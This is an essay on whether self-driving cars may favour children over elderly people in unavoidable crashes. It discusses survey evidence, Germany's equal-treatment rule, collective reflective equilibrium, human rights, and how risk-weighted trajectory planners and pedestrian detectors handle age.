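Supporters of reflective equilibrium can accept good debunking arguments as part of their background theories. Singer replies that a method broad enough to accommodate every objection is close to vacuous. He has a point, since the method doesn't provide a way to tell which debunking arguments are good. But it does require people to look for such arguments, which a car's designers could easily neglect to do.

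### Alternatives to an override

Suppose the judgment about the girl survives all of this. Designers could still try to accommodate it without overriding the principle of equal treatment.

In 1990 the philosopher Henry Richardson proposed that people can resolve many moral conflicts by specifying a norm, which means adding details about who, when, how or why. The narrower norm must still count as a version of the original. For example, "don't lie" might become "don't lie to people who are entitled to the truth". Richardson would justify the new clause by how well the whole set of norms fits together, so he too relies on reflective equilibrium. But with enough clauses, any exception can pass for an interpretation of the original norm. A reasonable safeguard is to ask whether each clause serves that norm's purpose.

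Rule 9 is so explicit that it leaves little room for specification, but the idea of equality behind it leaves more. Bergmann and colleagues distinguish equal treatment, which excludes differences based on features such as age, from equal consideration, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight and can therefore favour the person with more life ahead. Rule 9 requires equal treatment. If equal consideration is also a fair reading of equality, people who spare the girl disagree with the commission about what equality requires rather than rejecting it, and their intuition is some evidence for their reading.

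The British philosopher W. D. Ross offered another approach in 1930. He thought that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not harming them, and that each is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case. The outweighed duty still has some force, which is why a person may owe amends for not fulfilling it. On this view, the car's designers could have a real duty to treat the grandmother equally and a weightier duty to protect the child, so the case would refute neither principle.

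Ross gave no general ranking of the duties, so people have to weigh them case by case. Software can't do this unless somebody has first turned that judgment into instructions. Bergmann and colleagues observe that most ethical theories only set limits on what is allowed and leave the agent to find the right action within them, whereas a computer needs a definite procedure. They say this favours utilitarianism, but for technical rather than ethical reasons. If designers instead fix the weights of Ross's duties in advance, they have written a rule and lost the flexibility that made his approach attractive.

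### False, but right to follow

Designers could also follow equal treatment in Lin's case while admitting that it gives the wrong answer there, because making exceptions would lead to worse results overall. Rawls describes how utilitarians defend the strict precepts of everyday morality in this way. They think experience shows that people should depart from these precepts only in exceptional circumstances, though they don't regard the precepts as basic truths.

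Suppose drivers must wait at red lights, but in 50 of every 1,000 cases the junction is completely clear and waiting achieves nothing. Following the rule is then a mistake 50 times. If drivers may decide for themselves, suppose they recognise 45 of the 50 clear junctions but also mistake one in ten of the other 950 for clear. They now make 5 + 95 = 100 mistakes, and in 95 of them they drive into a junction that isn't clear, which can kill people.

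More generally, let h be the share of cases in which the rule is wrong, s the share of those that people recognise, and f the share of ordinary cases that they mistake for exceptions. Allowing exceptions reduces the number of mistakes only if:

h × s > (1 − h) × f

In the example, f would have to be below about 4.7%, and lower still if mistaken exceptions do more harm than needless obedience.

A principle is false if acting on it would be wrong in even one case it covers. It is still right to follow if a policy of following it does better than the realistic alternatives. For example, "Always wait at a red light" is false but right to follow. One convincing case is therefore enough to show that a principle is false, but to show that people should stop following it, we have to compare policies. Even if it would be better for the girl to survive, the car may still have had the right program.

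An act may also be right even if we shouldn't praise the person who does it. Singer thinks it would be right to push the man off the bridge to save five people, but he suggests withholding praise from anyone capable of it, in case they push people when it saves nobody.

Some of the usual reasons for strict rules, such as people's tendency to panic or make excuses, don't apply to cars. But a programmer can still write a bad exception, and the car will apply it every time its conditions are met, including when it misidentifies who is in front of it. A manufacturer that makes an exception for children will also have to respond to people who want one for pregnant women or doctors. The argument for keeping the rule depends on how often such exceptions would go wrong, which a thought experiment can't establish.

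### Five tests for sparing the child

The surveys support the fairly narrow judgment that if a car must hit either a child or an elderly person, and both are already in danger, it should spare the child. Whether this judgment should count against a principle depends on how people came to hold it and what else they believe.

The preference for sparing children is only partly stable under rewording. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured that Moral Machine visitors answered the same way whether they saw pictures or read descriptions. But both formats offered the same answers, and support for a neutral answer on age depended heavily on how researchers worded it. People who change their minds that easily don't have a considered judgment, and this counts against the majority for equal treatment as much as against the preference for children. Still, more than a fifth of participants declined to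 treat young and old equally even when the wording made equality sound kind.

The judgment does better on impartiality. Most participants were young and stood to gain from cars that spare the young, but the Moral Machine's older visitors also tended to favour sparing them. The veil-of-ignorance exercise made older participants much more willing to favour the younger patient, so self-interest may distort older people's answers too.

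Few of the people who hold the judgment were well informed. The survey respondents knew who would be hit, but they weren't asked to consider how an old person would feel walking past cars programmed to spare the young, and no 80-year-old argued the other side to them. When members of the public deliberated about intensive care, they rejected the fair innings principle. They were discussing patients in general rather than children, so they might have accepted priority for a child. But designers can't assume that an informed public would want to spare the young.

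At least one defensible reason supports the judgment, namely that people who die in childhood are among the worst off. Utilitarians and many contractualists reach the same verdict for other reasons, although Kantians reject it. It is less clear that people actually make the judgment for the first reason. Drivers in the simulator, for example, may have been responding partly to the child's size. That possibility weakens the intuition as evidence but not the reason itself, and anyone convinced by the reason no longer needs the intuition.

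Consistency is harder to establish. Savulescu and colleagues point out that doctors consider age when they allocate organs, and that QALYs favour younger patients. Those comparisons fit a crash in which both people are already in danger, but not one in which the car must leave the road to hit somebody who was safe. Bergmann and colleagues report that in roughly 90% of simulator trials, drivers did mount the pavement and hit one adult to save a group of adults on the road. Anyone who would do the same for a single child but would never take a ventilator away from an 83-year-old has two judgments that are difficult to reconcile.

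People also judge cars in general differently from cars they would buy themselves. In an earlier survey by the Moral Machine's researchers, which Savulescu and colleagues describe, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that protected them and their families at 50, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. Support for sparing the young might fall in the same way if the elderly person in the car's path were the buyer's mother.

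The judgment is therefore too unstable and too poorly informed to defeat Rule 9 on its own. But the reason behind it is good enough that defenders of the rule can't dismiss it as a prejudice like the preference for executives.

### No equilibrium on age

In 2018, Bergmann and colleagues compared their simulator results with the German code and concluded that norms and intuitions about age diverge and "thus there is no equilibrium". They apply Rawls's method to a whole society, which they think can justify a norm by adjusting both the norm and people's intuitions until the two match.

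When drivers had to hit either one person or a group, they hit the single person in 95.4% of trials. The main ethical theories permit this choice, and the commission cautiously allows programming that reduces injuries, so the drivers' choices and the principles agree about numbers. On age, the drivers overwhelmingly did what the commission forbids.

Bergmann and colleagues show that Rule 9 conflicts with the quick reactions of mostly young drivers. But Rawls's reflective equilibrium concerns considered judgments, and these drivers made their choices within four seconds, in a session that lasted about 14 minutes. The conflict might shrink or harden if the same people had a week to think.

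They want public authorities to explain the norms, society to discuss them, and the norms to be revisited if people's attitudes don't change significantly. They reject software based only on intuitions or only on political concerns, and they expect any agreement to shift as people get used to the cars. This proposal in effect leaves the final decision to intuitions, whereas Rawls does not. An attitude can survive years of discussion because it is right, but also because people are stubborn, as they were for centuries about the subordinate role of women.

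People's intuitions would move towards Rule 9 only if people came to see the girl's youth as many of them already see an executive's status, as something that influences their choice in a dilemma but that they don't want in a policy. Evidence that they react to children's small bodies, rather than their short lives, would help to persuade them.

Bringing the rule closer to the intuition would require letting cars favour children when everyone involved is already in danger. This exception would need a justification that didn't also support favouring the healthy over the sick. The best candidate is the claim that people who die in childhood are among the worst off, because it depends on how long someone has lived, not on how long they have left.

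## May public preferences set aside a rule of equal treatment?

Someone could accept that people who die in childhood are among the worst off and still doubt that anyone may impose this view on an 80-year-old who rejects it. A rule for self-driving cars based on the fair innings argument would do this, because it would apply to everyone who uses the street, including people who never bought such a car or answered a survey.

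A rule is legitimate if the people who make it are entitled to impose it on those who disagree, whether or not the rule is correct. A parliament has the authority to set even a foolish speed limit, but a manufacturer would have no authority to secretly install crash software, even if it were the morally best software.

Savulescu and colleagues hold that in a liberal democracy, a policy's legitimacy depends on whether the public helps shape it. A law that most people dislike can meet this standard if their elected representatives made it. Germany's statutory ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics does so because parliament enacted it. Rule 9 on its own had a weaker claim to legitimacy, since a minister chose the commission that wrote it. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, sees nothing wrong with trusting specialists but thinks it "unfortunate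 that citizens were not given an opportunity to voice their preferences" (quoted in Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair 2024, *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*).

### Letting the majority decide

One extreme view is that cars should do what most people want, and researchers have worked out how this might be done. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) describes a model that uses each Moral Machine visitor's choices to estimate how much the visitor valued, say, a young person's survival over an old person's. The model combines these estimates for a region. Another team used voting theory to turn visitors' preferences into decisions a car could make.

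Kim and colleagues object that treating the output as ethical guidance commits the naturalistic fallacy of deriving what people ought to do purely from facts about what they do or think. Arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest would be equally invalid. The argument for following the output would be valid if it included the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences. But Kim and colleagues think this premise is plainly unacceptable, since most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

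A defender of majority rule can avoid the fallacy by claiming only that the majority should decide when people share a road and disagree about its rules. This is an ordinary democratic principle, and it doesn't imply that the majority is right.

The more serious difficulty is that majorities may want to discriminate in ways nobody proposes to build into a car. The Moral Machine never asked visitors to choose by race or religion, but Savulescu and colleagues think the public would very likely favour its own groups if asked, because smaller studies have found people putting compatriots before foreigners and sometimes discriminating by race. Kim and colleagues observe that leaving race out of the website was itself an ethical choice. The Moral Machine's researchers had therefore already used a principle to limit what visitors could vote on, and a defender of Rule 9 can ask why they didn't leave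 age out too.

Letting public preferences set aside equal treatment risks what John Stuart Mill called the tyranny of the majority. Age is a less obvious case than race, because most people in a young majority expect to be old one day and so have some reason to consider how the rule would affect them then. Paulo and colleagues nevertheless use age in their example of a vote that shouldn't count, in which a population that is 70% elderly votes on whether cars should save the elderly or the young. If that vote is suspect, the same objection applies when a mostly young population votes to spare the young.

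It is also unclear which majority a manufacturer that sells cars worldwide should follow, since public preferences differ between regions. In the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for people who obey the law. In the Southern cluster, visitors favoured people of high status almost as strongly as they favoured the young. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, asks whether manufacturers would need a different version of the software for each country. This isn't absurd, since traffic laws already differ between countries.

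Buyers could instead choose their own settings. Savulescu and colleagues reject this because people would program their cars to save themselves and their families. Pedestrians would also have no say in settings that put their lives at risk.

### Leaving the public out

John Harris, the philosopher behind the fair innings argument, is at the other extreme. In his 2020 article *The Immoral Machine*, he called the Moral Machine experiment "useless" and found it "outrageous in the extreme" that citizens or companies might decide who lives and who dies by preference.

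One of Harris's arguments is legal. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to survive. Much later, English judges allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the weaker twin would die, but only after a long and careful legal process. He infers that a mature democracy can't settle such matters in advance through a website.

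He also argues that public morality develops slowly and often painfully, through history, literature and personal experience, so instant answers to something like a computer game don't express it. He compares polling people on ethics to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would prefer. *Machine Ethics* similarly objects that parents would be furious if a school taught ethics by telling children to imitate the majority.

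Paulo and colleagues answer the legal argument by pointing out that laws change. Democratic lawmakers may consider what people want, provided the result respects constitutional rights. The sailors also faced a sudden emergency, whereas a rule for cars covers situations that will recur.

Harris's second argument is stronger, but it counts only against quick polls, not against consulting the public. If twelve citizens spent several weekends hearing evidence, including from people in their eighties, their verdict would not be thoughtless. The comparison with the flat Earth also assumes that some people are better placed than others to know the moral facts. That assumption is awkward for Harris, because he qualified the fair innings argument partly on the ground that it seemed invidious for rescuers to prefer the young in every case, and surveys try to record that kind of reaction.

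The best objection to ignoring public preferences is that people don't agree on a moral theory to replace them. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, Kantians hold that everyone has equal dignity, and contractualists put everyone in the same position behind the veil of ignorance. All claim to treat people as equals, but they disagree about whether to spare the girl or the grandmother. Savulescu and colleagues worry that policymakers would pick whichever theory or expert suits the views they already hold, replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few".

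### Collective reflective equilibrium

Savulescu and colleagues offer a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP), which tries to avoid both extremes. It resembles Rawls's method for individuals, but it starts from the public's judgments and ends in a policy. It has roughly five steps.

1. Researchers collect data on what the public wants, usually through large surveys.

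2. They screen the data and discard preferences that depend on wording, the order of the questions or a passing mood. Respondents must understand the issue, have time to think and represent the whole population. Where possible, researchers also compare answers with behaviour. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, but more than 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do.

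3. Deliberators test the preferences that remain against several ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy. If all or most reasonable theories reject it, they drop it, however popular it is.

4. Citizens' juries discuss the issue where this is feasible, and their conclusions go to a smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers and technical experts. This group isn't supposed to consult its own intuitions. It acts for the public, looking for the best fit between the public's intuitions and the competing theories.

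5. The group recommends a policy, and the ordinary democratic process decides whether to adopt it.

Rawls's method may lead a person to revise their theory. CREP is used only to check how well each existing theory fits the preference in question, because a government can't wait for philosophers to agree before it licenses a car. A policy that several theories support also gains legitimacy, since officials can justify it to more of the people it binds.

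For the third step, the deliberators must decide which theories to include. They could use the principles most people already hold, which would favour legitimacy, or those philosophers take most seriously after decades of criticism, which would favour justification. Savulescu and colleagues prefer the second but want some balance, because a policy based on theories only academics believe would be hard to defend in public.

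They admit they have no "ready recipe" for a popular preference that some theories support and others reject, such as the preference for sparing the young. They say a policy based on such a preference may be legitimate but has only a qualified moral justification.

### Running age through the procedure

Savulescu and colleagues find the Moral Machine's data on age fairly robust, partly because no demographic group reversed the preference for sparing the young. But when Bigman and Gray offered a neutral answer on age, changing its wording lowered support for it by 16 percentage points. Under CREP's rule about wording, this drop should have been a reason to send the data back for more work.

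Survey preferences also need screening for the respondent's point of view. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes experiments in which people who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice a pedestrian than people who imagined being the pedestrian. The bias was limited, since most people who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice the passenger. A survey on age could check for this bias by asking some respondents to imagine being the grandmother.

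At the testing stage, utilitarians and probably contractualists favour the young, while Kantians refuse to consider age. Savulescu and colleagues limit the result to large differences. They take the coin tosses over newborns with nearly equal prospects as a sign that people behind the veil wouldn't want small differences to count. Even for large differences, they say only that a car "might" spare the younger person, and they leave the question of age open to further deliberation and research.

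Utilitarians and contractualists support saving more lives, while the Kantian position resists it, so the theories divide over numbers in the same way as over age. Savulescu and colleagues nevertheless give the preference for saving more people a strong claim to shape policy. The screening can explain why they treat numbers and age differently, though the theories can't. According to Paulo and colleagues, when Bigman and Gray offered participants a neutral answer that didn't hide the killing, 81.6% still wanted to save more lives, but only 38.8% wanted to save the young.

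(Hölzer believes that the figures for numbers are the wrong way round, and that 81.6% wanted equal treatment. This is probably a misreading. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% chose equal treatment on numbers, and the new wording in the second study reduced support for equality on age. It would be strange if the same change had more than doubled it on numbers.)

It also matters whether the two theories that favour the young are independent. The version of contractualism used in this test favours what a self-interested person would choose without knowing who they are, and such a person mostly wants more years of life. Utilitarians count those years too. Savulescu and colleagues cite research showing that choices made behind the veil of ignorance often closely match utilitarian ones, and they treat the match as support. But it could equally mean that both theories rely on the same reason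 and that CREP has counted it twice.

Savulescu went further in a later article, *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (2025). He considers a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old who would each live another 20 years if they got a ventilator. Utilitarians have no reason to prefer either, but the public in his team's survey strongly favoured the younger patient. Savulescu suggests that she deserves the ventilator more because she has had less life. "Deserves" is an odd word here, since she has done nothing to earn it. The idea is closer to the claim that people who die young are worse off.

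A gap of 15 years is also not much larger than the ten-year gap for which Savulescu and his colleagues had proposed tossing a coin. He says he has no definitive argument for favoring the young and accepts that people in East Asia, or in a Germany influenced by Kant, might reach another conclusion. Even so, he has used much the same method, which he helped invent, to reach two different answers about how much age should count.

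### Human rights as a tie-breaker

The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair use CREP to reach the opposite result. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), they argue that public opinion should influence how the law treats these crashes. According to Hölzer's review, they present the argument as a dialogue between two invented professors, Principia, who distrusts surveys of laypeople, and Skeptico, who thinks philosophers can learn from careful surveys.

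Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights to the procedure, to break the tie when preferences and theories don't give a clear answer. They argue that these rights record an international agreement on fundamental values, which societies reached through "long and arduous social processes". If the data come from only one part of the world, Paulo and Kirchmair would use that region's human rights instead.

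On age, Paulo and Kirchmair contrast the preference for the young found in the Moral Machine experiment with the 61.1% in Bigman and Gray's second study who wanted the car to ignore personal features. The theories also conflict, so Paulo and Kirchmair call the moral verdict unclear. They then appeal to the human right to equality, which includes a ban on age discrimination "in most jurisdictions", and conclude that cars should ignore age.

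Some of the disagreement with Savulescu and colleagues comes from differences in survey design. Respondents show a strong preference for sparing the young when they must choose, but are divided when they can give a neutral answer. The tie-breaker matters only if the public is divided.

Hölzer is a doctoral researcher at Hamburg University of Technology who also works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz. He welcomes the tie-breaker but has several objections. Paulo and Kirchmair say that a policy has more support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits moral theories, but they don't explain how to balance the two. Suppose 60% of the public and one theory favour a policy, while 40% and two theories oppose it. The method doesn't determine whether this is a tie, so a government could declare one whenever it wanted human rights to decide.

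He also doubts that the tie-breaker adds a new moral reason. Kantians already object to distinctions by age because everyone has equal dignity, and human rights forbid discrimination for much the same reason. If so, equal dignity counts twice, in the Kantian theory and again in the tie-breaker, while the girl's loss counts only once.

Paulo and Kirchmair have a reasonable answer to this if the tie-breaker is meant to provide legitimacy. People who disagree about the girl can still recognise that their country has signed a treaty, just as players who disagree about a tackle can recognise the referee's authority. An agreement can settle what the state may do without adding any moral insight. But this answer works only if human rights law forbids programming cars to take age into account.

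Even then, Hölzer points out, human rights may exclude some policies without selecting one. A car that chose at random and a car that stayed in its lane would both ignore age. Human rights offer more guidance in a case like Lin's, where going straight kills both people. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the state's duty to protect life might require a car to save one person when both would otherwise die. That would be a reason to turn, but it would not determine which way.

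### What human rights law says about age

The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's right to life and forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of its rights "on any ground such as sex, race, colour" or "other status". Age isn't on the list, so a lawyer would have to include it under "other status". The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights does name age.

Both texts allow some distinctions by age. Under the Convention, different treatment counts as discrimination only if it lacks an objective and reasonable justification. EU employment law also lets states justify some differences in treatment by age, so compulsory retirement can be lawful. The law is usually stricter about distinctions by race and sex, partly because almost everyone passes through each age.

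Even when lives are at stake, it can be unclear whether the law allows age limits. Savulescu recounts that during the pandemic, many people in Britain believed an age limit for ventilators would break discrimination law, while others disputed this. Doctors instead used a measure of frailty, which he regards as a proxy for how likely patients were to survive, and how long and how well they would live.

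If human rights forbid only unjustified distinctions by age, a court applying Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker would still have to decide whether the child's greater loss justifies sparing the child, which is what the theories disagree about. The tie-breaker does put the burden of proof on whoever wants to treat old people worse, and that burden is very heavy when the treatment is death. Germany's guarantee of dignity may rule out the comparison altogether, although no court has decided this for age. The EU's ban on weighing people by personal characteristics settles what manufacturers may sell in Europe, but it is a technical regulation that the EU could amend, not a human right.

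### Reasons that everyone can accept

Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* suggests another way to handle the disagreement. He starts from what he calls reasonable pluralism, the idea that free people who think carefully will go on holding different religions and moral philosophies however much they argue. A state that bases a fundamental rule on only one of these outlooks can't justify the rule to citizens who hold the others. It should justify such rules with public reasons, which all reasonable citizens can accept whatever else they believe.

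A rule about whom a car may kill concerns the right to life, so it clearly counts as fundamental. To apply the approach, officials would first identify commitments that citizens with different outlooks already share, such as a ban on using people as mere instruments or a duty to reduce avoidable harm. They would then look for the most plausible way to fit these commitments together, revising any that conflict. A survey can help identify shared commitments, but it doesn't count as a vote. A three-quarters majority for sparing the young would not settle the question if the remaining quarter had reasonable grounds to object.

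CREP looks for policies that several theories support, each for its own reasons, whereas the Rawlsian approach starts from what citizens already hold in common. One clear attraction of the Rawlsian approach for a rule about crashes is that citizens have less reason to overturn a rule they see as following from their own convictions. A policy that is merely a bargain between groups may last only as long as the balance of power between them, and an ageing electorate could reverse a rule that favours the young.

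The reason "the child has had less life" passes the easiest part of the test of whether all reasonable citizens can accept it. It doesn't depend on a religion or on utilitarianism, and anyone can understand it and check it against birth certificates. It is a much stronger candidate than "the executive is worth more than the homeless man", which contradicts the equal standing of citizens.

But a citizen can accept that the child has had less life, and even that this makes the child's death worse, without accepting that it weakens the grandmother's claim to protection. Someone might believe that each life belongs equally to God, or that the state owes everyone the same protection however long they have already had it. Neither position is unreasonable, and the members of the public who rejected the fair innings principle for intensive care didn't need a special doctrine to do so. Public debate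 may therefore properly consider that one life has been shorter, but citizens don't share the judgment that this outweighs equal protection.

Supporters of the child can make the same complaint about Rule 9. If a ban on considering age depends on a Kantian view of dignity, utilitarians can reasonably reject it too. The best alternative justification available is that the ban imposes less on the person who loses. Under an impartial rule, the grandmother or the girl may die through bad luck, but under a rule that spares the young, the state tells the grandmother in advance that she is the one to hit. She can reasonably demand a stronger justification for that than either of them could demand for a random choice.

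That argument is weaker when the alternative to considering age is to let both people die. But an impartial rule does not require letting both die, because the car can choose at random between the two manoeuvres that would each save one person.

If citizens share too few commitments to settle a question, a society could temporarily hold cars to roughly the same rules as human drivers. In Germany this would keep the ban on hitting an old bystander to save a stranger's child. But the rules for drivers make allowances for reflex and panic, and programmers need more exact rules. A society could also refuse to license the cars until its citizens agreed, but that would be a poor choice if the cars prevent most of the crashes in which the question arises.

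If a legislature concluded that both sparing the child and choosing at random were compatible with equal citizenship, it could reasonably let public opinion decide between them. A manufacturer couldn't use a survey to make the same choice, because the people its cars would put at risk haven't authorized it to decide for them.

### Will people reject cars that ignore their intuitions?

A more practical argument for following the public doesn't require the public to be right. If people refuse to ride in cars that treat a child like anyone else, or campaign to ban them, safer cars will arrive later and more people will die in ordinary crashes. Unavoidable choices between a child and an old person are so rare that letting cars spare the young might cause few deaths, while faster adoption might save thousands of lives.

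This would be a serious moral reason if people behaved that way, but there is little evidence that they do. The Moral Machine team predicted an outcry over children's deaths without measuring one. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a 2026 study using traffic simulations, suggests that ethical settings "may foster public trust" by ensuring that cars minimise harm and treat road users with due care, which an impartial car could also do.

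Matching a self-driving car's software to people's moral views wouldn't guarantee sales, because people can evidently endorse a rule and still avoid the car that follows it. In one survey, participants approved of cars that save the most lives but were reluctant to buy one. They also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government made such programming compulsory. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that governments should use incentives or even compulsion where more ethical cars sell worse.

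Acceptance could also fall if cars favoured the young. De Freitas and Cikara found that people were outraged by cars that deliberately kill members of a group, including the old. Many older people stand to gain from self-driving cars once they can no longer drive, but they might not welcome one that would steer towards them in an emergency.

Bigman and Gray's third study comes closest to a direct test. Most participants chose to allow the car that ignored personal features, but the study didn't include a car that made an exception only for children. To find out how people would respond to such a car, researchers would have to describe both cars' programs in full to people of all ages and ask which car they would ride in and which they would allow on their own street.

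## Can a car use a person's age, and does every use rank lives?

An engineer fully describing the program of a car that makes an exception for children would have to show where the program uses a person's age. Age could change the estimate of how likely the car is to hit the person, the estimate of how badly the collision would hurt them, or how much importance the designers give to the person's survival. Only the last of these uses clearly ranks lives.

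### How a planner compares manoeuvres

Engineers call the part of the software that chooses the car's path the planner. Many times a second, it compares the manoeuvres open to the car. A simple planner concerned only with safety gives each manoeuvre *a* a cost:

C(a) = Σ w_i · p_i(a) · s_i(a)

Here p_i(a) is the probability that manoeuvre a makes the car collide with person i, and s_i(a) is the severity of that collision for them, on a scale from 0 for no injury to 1 for death. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm to that person. The planner multiplies this by the person's risk weight, w_i, and adds up the results for everyone nearby (Σ). The car takes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. If every weight is 1, the car minimises total expected harm regardless of who suffers it.

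Children run into the road more often than adults, which is a reason to raise p for them. Old people die at lower impact speeds, which is a reason to raise s for them. A designer who thought that a child's death was a greater loss than an old person's would raise w for children.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a working planner based on expected harm, and they have released its code. The planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk each one poses to each road user. Among the paths within a maximum acceptable risk, it picks the one with the best combination of risk, comfort and progress. If no path is within that limit, it chooses by risk alone.

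A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner uses those predictions to calculate collision probabilities. To estimate severity, the team fitted a formula to American crash records. It gives the chance of at least a serious injury based on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle and place of the impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. The team deliberately left out age and gender, in line with ethics committees and the law in many countries. The formula therefore gives the same severity for an 80-year-old pedestrian as for a 20-year-old in the same collision.

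Geisslinger and colleagues don't think that minimising total harm is enough, so they combine four principles:

J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

The weights in this formula apply to principles rather than people. J_B is the average risk to everyone involved. J_E is the average gap in risk between pairs of people, so it penalises a path that makes most people safer by putting one person in great danger. J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The team takes this idea from Rawls's concern for the worst-off. J_R reduces the penalty for risks to people responsible for the danger.

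That last term reintroduces personal risk weights. If a pedestrian has a responsibility score of 0.3, only 70% of their risk counts in the average. Breaking traffic rules raises the score, and drivers of motor vehicles get a small score simply because their vehicles are heavy. The score must stay below 1, so that everyone's risk counts for something. Unlike Schuster's proposal, the rule has no exception for children, so the risk to a girl who chased a ball into the road would count for less than the risk to an adult waiting at the kerb.

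The team compared its planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, one that minimised only the risk to the car and one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the team's planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the one that protected only the car, while the risk to the car was similar. The evidence from simulated crashes was weaker, because there were few of them and the harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. The simulated traffic also followed fixed paths, so the team couldn't test the responsibility term. The team weighted all the principles equally for the experiment and left society to choose the actual weights.

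Later planners have kept much of this design. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same average, equality and worst-case terms to train a driving system by trial and error. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues object that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate every risk from the car's point of view. A driver with the self-driving car in their blind spot can't predict what it will do, and the car may treat an overtaking manoeuvre as safe when the other driver can't react to it.

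Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that balanced everyone's perspective with one that considered only its own. The balanced car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk, and the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. They had to set the other road users' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. They also say that the earlier planner ignores differences in severity between the two parties to a crash. That criticism seems unfair, because the earlier planner's formula gives the lighter party a greater change of speed and therefore more harm.

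Tolksdorf and colleagues don't use age either, but their approach suggests a way to protect some children without it. A planner could leave more room for a pedestrian of any age who is facing away from the car or standing behind a van, because that person probably hasn't seen the car.

### What a higher weight for children would do

Suppose a child would face a 30% risk of death if the car stayed on course, and an old person would face a 40% risk if it swerved. Each figure accounts for both the probability of a collision and the probability of dying in it.

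C(stay) = w_child × 0.30

C(swerve) = w_old × 0.40

With equal weights the car stays on course, because 0.30 is less than 0.40. Staying also fits the equality principle better, because it leaves a smaller gap in risk between the two people. If the old person's weight is 1, the car swerves only when the child's weight is above 0.40 ÷ 0.30, or about 1.33.

In a hundred such emergencies, staying on course would kill about 30 children and swerving would kill about 40 old people. A designer who sets the child's weight at 1.5 accepts ten extra deaths so that the old die instead of the young. This tradeoff doesn't arise in Lin's case, because whoever the car hits is certain to die. A weight of 1.01 would be enough to save the girl there, with no extra deaths. On a real road the two risks will almost never be equal, and designers have to decide how many more old people may die for each child they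 save. A planner that counted remaining years, with 75 for the girl and ten for the grandmother, would use a weight of 7.5.

The car also has to know that the figure ahead is a child. Let q be the probability that it is, and suppose that otherwise it is an adult with a weight of 1 who faces the same risk. With a child's weight of 1.5, the expected weight of the figure is 1.5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 0.5q. The car should swerve only if:

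(1 + 0.5q) × 0.30 > 0.40

This requires q, the car's estimated probability that the person is a child, to be above two-thirds. The threshold depends heavily on the weight.

| Child's weight | How sure the car must be before it swerves |
|---|---|
| 1.34 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 7.5 | 5% |

If the car gave age a small weight, its estimates of people's ages would hardly ever be certain enough to change what it does, but if it gave age a large weight, it would swerve into an old person on the slight chance that the short figure in front of it was a child.

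### What cars can tell about age

Hölzer writes that current systems can't reliably detect age and can't always tell how many people are in front of them. He identifies three sources of error. Small bodies are harder for sensors to detect, training data may contain too few examples of some groups, and engineers who check only a system's overall accuracy may not notice that it does badly on a particular group.

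Research on software that finds pedestrians in camera images supports him on children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported that the leading programs of the time performed clearly worse on children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on street photographs from Europe and the United States. They used only pedestrians who were reasonably large in the picture and mostly unobstructed, and two people labelled each one as a child or an adult. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults.

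All eight detectors were significantly worse at finding children than adults. The detector with the lowest miss rate for children missed 26.1% of them and 5.2% of adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults, although the main set of night photographs contained only 68 children. Li and colleagues suspect that size is responsible, since the people the detectors missed tended to take up less of the picture, as children do. Gender and skin tone made little difference overall. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still lists children among the people that detectors miss more often, and extends this kind of testing to posture and to people partly hidden by other objects.

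These rates probably overstate how often a robotaxi would fail to notice a child. Li and colleagues tested research software on single photographs, whereas a moving car sees the same person many times and may also have laser and radar sensors. But the gap matters for any scheme of risk weights, because a person the car hasn't detected has, in effect, a weight of zero. If a car worked from single images with these average miss rates, a child would on average count for only about 74% as much as an adult (56.1 ÷ 76.2). Raising the official weight for children wouldn't help those the software missed. Anyone who wants cars to protect children should therefore give better detection, which no ethics code forbids, much higher priority than a special weight.

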